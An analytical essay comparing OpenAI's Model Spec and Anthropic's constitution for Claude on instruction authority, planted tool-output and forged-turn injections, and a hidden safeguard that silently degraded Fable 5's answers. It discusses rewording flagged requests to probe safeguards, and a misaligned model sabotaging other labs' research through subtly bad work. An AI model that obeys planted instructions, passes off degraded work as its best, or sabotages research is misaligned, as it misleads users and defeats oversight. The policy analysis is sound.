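OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. Since September 2025, the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, not even OpenAI through a system message. Guidelines are defaults that a user can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. A user can't override the rule against helping to make a bomb, but a user who asks for a roast can override the default against abuse.

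Text from elsewhere has no authority by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version from 2024, quotes the rule that models should treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. OpenAI loosened this rule slightly in October 2025. A model may now treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, an agent asked to install a program can reasonably follow the installation steps in the program's documentation.

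The 2025 versions also give no authority to the assistant's own messages, so a planted turn in which the model appears to approve a payment doesn't authorise it. Like the ranking in the Harmony guide, this rule doesn't help against forged reasoning that contains no command. It also gives the model no way to check whether it wrote the text.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions as well as their literal instructions. The revision changes the chain of command and adds a section on using conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct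 the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on a fixed order of authority. Claude generally trusts Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude), then users. It should treat an operator roughly as a new employee treats a reasonable employer, following instructions even without an explanation if they have a plausible business purpose. Claude should treat documents, search results and tool outputs as information, and shouldn't obey instructions in them just because they are there.

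The constitution also says that operators can insert text during a conversation. Claude should by default assume it is not talking to Anthropic and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. This protects against impostors, but it also means Anthropic needs some way to prove that its own messages are genuine.

The constitution's guidance on channels is more relevant to forged reasoning than the Model Spec is. It tells Claude to match its trust to a channel's security and never to assume that a channel is completely secure. A channel that only Claude can write to is usually safer than one that operators or users can write to, though this depends on how easily others could corrupt it and whether Claude can inspect it. By that standard, Claude has good reason to trust its native reasoning more than a web page, but not completely. Claude can't inspect the server,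 so it has to take most of the channel's security on trust.

### Do the rules bind the companies?

Both documents mainly govern how the model behaves. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz noticed in 2025 that when OpenAI moved all its rules inside the chain of command, whoever held the top level could change the rest. OpenAI has since separated the root level from the system level, so an ordinary system message can no longer override the root rules. But OpenAI still writes the root rules, and the ranking doesn't protect against changes to the model's activations, because those changes aren't instructions.

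In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to transparency about significant changes to model behaviour in its own consumer products, including changes made through system messages. That commitment would probably cover a hidden safeguard like Fable 5's if OpenAI put it in ChatGPT. But the commitment doesn't cover developers who use the API, and OpenAI might satisfy it by publishing a general description of the safeguard. Anthropic published such a description in its system card, but didn't tell users when the safeguard had affected a particular answer.

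The constitution has a rule that closely fits this case, but it applies to Claude rather than to Anthropic. When Claude helps with a task, it must either do its best or make clear where it is holding back. It must not deliberately pass off a worse answer as its best. Suppose a researcher asked Fable 5 to speed up a training pipeline and the server steered the model towards a mediocre solution. Claude might honestly present that solution as its best work. It would not have broken the rule, because it did not hold back deliberately, but the researcher would still be misled in the way the rule is meant to prevent.

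Anthropic also held operators to a standard it didn't meet itself. Under the constitution, an operator can restrict what Claude does but can't stop it from telling users what it won't help with, so users can look for help elsewhere. The hidden safeguard kept that information from users.

Mythos 5 made a related criticism when Anthropic asked it to edit the constitution. In 77% of sessions, it changed the passage about what Anthropic owes Claude for accepting constraints, usually to make those obligations more concrete and verifiable. It objected that the constitution makes specific demands on Claude but uses aspirational language about Anthropic. It also objected to treating published norms as a substitute for honesty with someone who hasn't read them. A model's edits depend on its training and don't prove that a rule is wrong, but both objections apply to a warning on an inside page of a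 319-page document.

### Probing a safeguard, and mistaking it for a fault

The case for secrecy is that a visible safeguard is easier to get around, because people can reword a flagged request and see whether the new version passes. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that visible safeguards therefore have to be robust, which takes time, while invisible ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives, so some people may have lost access to Fable 5's answers that they would have kept under the secret version.

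A rough calculation shows how much harder silent weakening is to detect. Suppose it lowers the model's success rate on a type of task from p₁ = 80% to p₂ = 60%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version of the request, which is about 78. With a visible flag, one run is enough.

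The same arithmetic also weakens the case for secrecy. A well-funded company trying to copy Claude can afford 156 runs and will think of making them, while a graduate student who gets one poor answer can't afford them and may waste a week on that answer. Secrecy therefore protects Anthropic least against the people it was most worried about, and it harms honest users the most.

Honest users may also mistake ordinary faults for deliberate safeguards. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally lowered a third, Extended, which it didn't restore until 4 February. During those 25 days, an Extended user who noticed worse answers could have wrongly blamed the prompt, the task or a deliberate restriction. Once a company says it sometimes weakens answers on purpose, anyone affected by such a fault may suspect a safeguard, including the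 vast majority of users the company never meant to restrict.

The confusion could hide a more serious problem, which is sabotage by a misaligned model. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic lists such sabotage of research at other AI developers as a risk it has to assess. Those developers are well placed to notice if Claude starts doing subtly bad work, but with a hidden safeguard in place, they could not have told whether the model or Anthropic was responsible.

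Providers also have ways to make probing harder without hiding the result. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, so an account that sends 50 variants of a flagged request leaves a record. A notice can name the category of a flagged request without revealing which words triggered it. Determined attackers will still learn something from each refusal, but hiding the safeguard to slow them down would have made every user doubt the answers.

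Users still have no technical way to check that Anthropic has stopped. The critics knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic described it in the system card, and a company that wanted to avoid a similar backlash could omit the description.
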